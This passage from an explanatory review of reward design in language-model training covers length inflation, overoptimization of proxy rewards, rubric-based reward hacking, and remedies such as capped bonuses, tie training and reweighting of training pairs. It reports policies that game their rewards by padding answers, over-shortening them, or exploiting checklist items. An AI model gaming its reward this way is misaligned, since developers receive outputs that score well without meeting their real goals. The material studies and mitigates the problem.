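| Clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Log-sigmoid, from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The clipped reward may have failed because its limits moved up along with the policy's scores. The sigmoid may have succeeded without matching the true value of length or anything else. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make that harder. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that a stable critic accounts for much of the benefit. The sigmoid also lengthened the period in which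 a policy had both a high reward and a high win rate, so exactly when developers stopped training mattered less.

Moskovitz and colleagues come closer to giving each feature its own stopping point. They trained a small model to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As training increased either reward, evaluation scores rose and then fell, at turning points they call proxy points. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach but not exceed its proxy point. The weights on the two rewards change during training and can become negative if a reward overshoots. With the same number of tuning runs, this method did better than PPO with fixed weights.

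The best stopping points for the two rewards were different when found together than when found separately, and the points found together gave better results. How much of a feature is desirable can therefore depend on what else the reward includes.

Two newer methods change how length combines with quality. The company's reward adds the two, so extra length can make up for a factual mistake. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) finds the same problem with penalties meant to keep answers short. Whatever the penalty's weight, policies quickly learned to shorten their answers, which severely hurt performance. The paper instead multiplies the task reward by the length term, so brevity adds no reward unless the answer also succeeds. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) gives a limited bonus for brevity only to answers that the quality score already favors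 and that are shorter than the average of those answers, so the bonus can't turn a bad answer into a good one. But the average comes from the current policy, so the standard for a short answer gets stricter as the policy's answers get shorter, and only the quality score prevents them from becoming too short.

### Whether designers endorse the feature or the curve

A designer can endorse a different amount of reward for extra length in a 200-word answer than in a 1,500-word one. For example, a designer can endorse 0.3f − 0.2f² without asking how hard the reward will be optimized. On this view, the company that accepts the straight-line bonus when selecting among four drafts has accepted an approximation that is good enough for answers of 150 to 250 words. This removes much of the disagreement between the two camps, at least where the problem is that selection reaches lengths nobody checked.

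A curve for length alone can't deal with padding, because it gives two 230-word answers the same score even if one is much worse because it is full of filler. A curve that scores each answer separately can't deal with goblins either.

Designers would also have to know the curve in places where they have no data. Zhao and colleagues fitted the relation between length and a reward model's score, and found that the score rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. But designers can't rely on that curve, because it describes what the reward model had learned, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues had trouble predicting even the proxy's own scores under stronger optimization than they had measured.

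Written criteria usually don't specify how much of a feature is too much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 12,956 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while 8.6% rewarded it for leaving something out. After training, policies satisfied 42.5% of the first kind of item, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second kind than before.

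The company could collect the missing data by asking its chatbot for answers of 600 and 1,500 words and having people judge them. This would be worth doing, though a trained policy might fill 1,500 words quite differently. The company could also stop rewarding extra length beyond 250 words, the longest draft anyone has checked. The next table compares the options in the bell-curve example, showing each one's improvement over having no length bonus at the same λ.

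| λ | Straight-line bonus | Bonus that stops at 250 words | Bonus that follows true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| 5 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| 10 | −0.90 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| 30 | −13.50 | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Without limit | Falls without limit | −0.24 | +0.31 |

Extra length stops helping at 219 words, so the 250-word cap is too high. Even so, the capped bonus never does worse than no bonus by more than about 0.24, however strong the optimization. A cap anywhere up to about 237 words would never have done worse than no bonus. The designers don't need to know how quickly quality falls among very long answers. With the cap, their verdict doesn't quite hold at every strength, but the cap limits how wrong it can be and stays with the reward model when somebody else uses it.

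### Removing the feature

Designers who are sure that a feature shouldn't count can try to make the reward ignore it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* why collecting more comparisons won't achieve this. In their linear model of DPO, training gives weight to an irrelevant feature if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it correlates with something that matters. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so drawing more pairs from it doesn't remove them. Moya and colleagues call the result a latent vulnerability, which does harm only when the correlation changes.

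Their remedy is tie training. They add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways, and pick the "winner" of each pair at random. If the model scores one of the two higher, it loses more when the label goes against it than it gains when the label agrees, so on average training pushes the scores together. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the feature's weight that remains is at most

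a / (a + (1 − a)·s)

where a is the fraction of ordinary pairs in the data, and s is how much the feature varies within ties compared with ordinary pairs. With 25% ties and s = 5, no more than 37.5% of the weight remains.

The test used a 1-billion-parameter language model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. During training, irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age correlated almost perfectly with the better choice. The table shows how often the model then chose the better hotel.

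| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) get better results from fewer ties by choosing those on which the model's scores differ most. On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task in which safe answers usually came with more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

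Ties have an advantage over methods that need a list of features, because they can reduce the weight on features nobody has thought of, as long as some of the pairs happen to differ in them. But someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, and *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties from natural data. A commenter on the forum post suggested having a careful judge pick ties to correct a hasty judge's errors. The post's author agreed that this should work, but added that tie training can't improve a model beyond the careful judge's level.

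The theory also assumes that the designers' preferences don't depend on the irrelevant features. This holds for lobby size but not for length. In the bell-curve example, answers of 200 and 237 words are equally good if they are otherwise alike. Training on such ties would push a straight-line bonus toward zero, losing its benefit between those lengths. A reward model that can learn curves might instead learn to score both lengths equally and the lengths between them higher. The ties would then correct its response to length without removing the feature.

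In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweight existing training pairs. They estimate each pair's susceptibility, which is how much the reward model's errors on a set of test comparisons would change if the pair had more weight. They then choose weights that should make the model better on comparisons where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and worse on comparisons where the right answer is. Finally, they retrain the model with those weights.

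A 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons in which style favored the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on those in which style favored the right one. Overall accuracy barely changed. The model also got much worse at judging answers to harmless requests that merely sound unsafe. The team traced this decline to a small group of training pairs and confirmed it by leaving them out. The same weights worked for smaller and larger models of the same family, and partly for one from another family.

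After the reweighting, the gap between comparisons in which style helped and those in which it misled was still 17 points, down from 45. Tie training also leaves some weight on the unwanted features. In the bell-curve example, cutting the length bonus to 37.5% of its original size would raise the break-even point from λ = 5 to about 13, or from 13.6 nats to roughly 90. That is a wide safety margin, but a long enough training run could still exceed it.

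Fu and colleagues also tested ODIN, a method that trains one output of the reward model to correlate with length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then uses only the second. After PPO, the policy's answers were about four times as long as at the start, longer than with any other method they tried. Its length-corrected win rate was 0.0%. A score that is uncorrelated with length across ordinary answers can still be highest for some very long ones.
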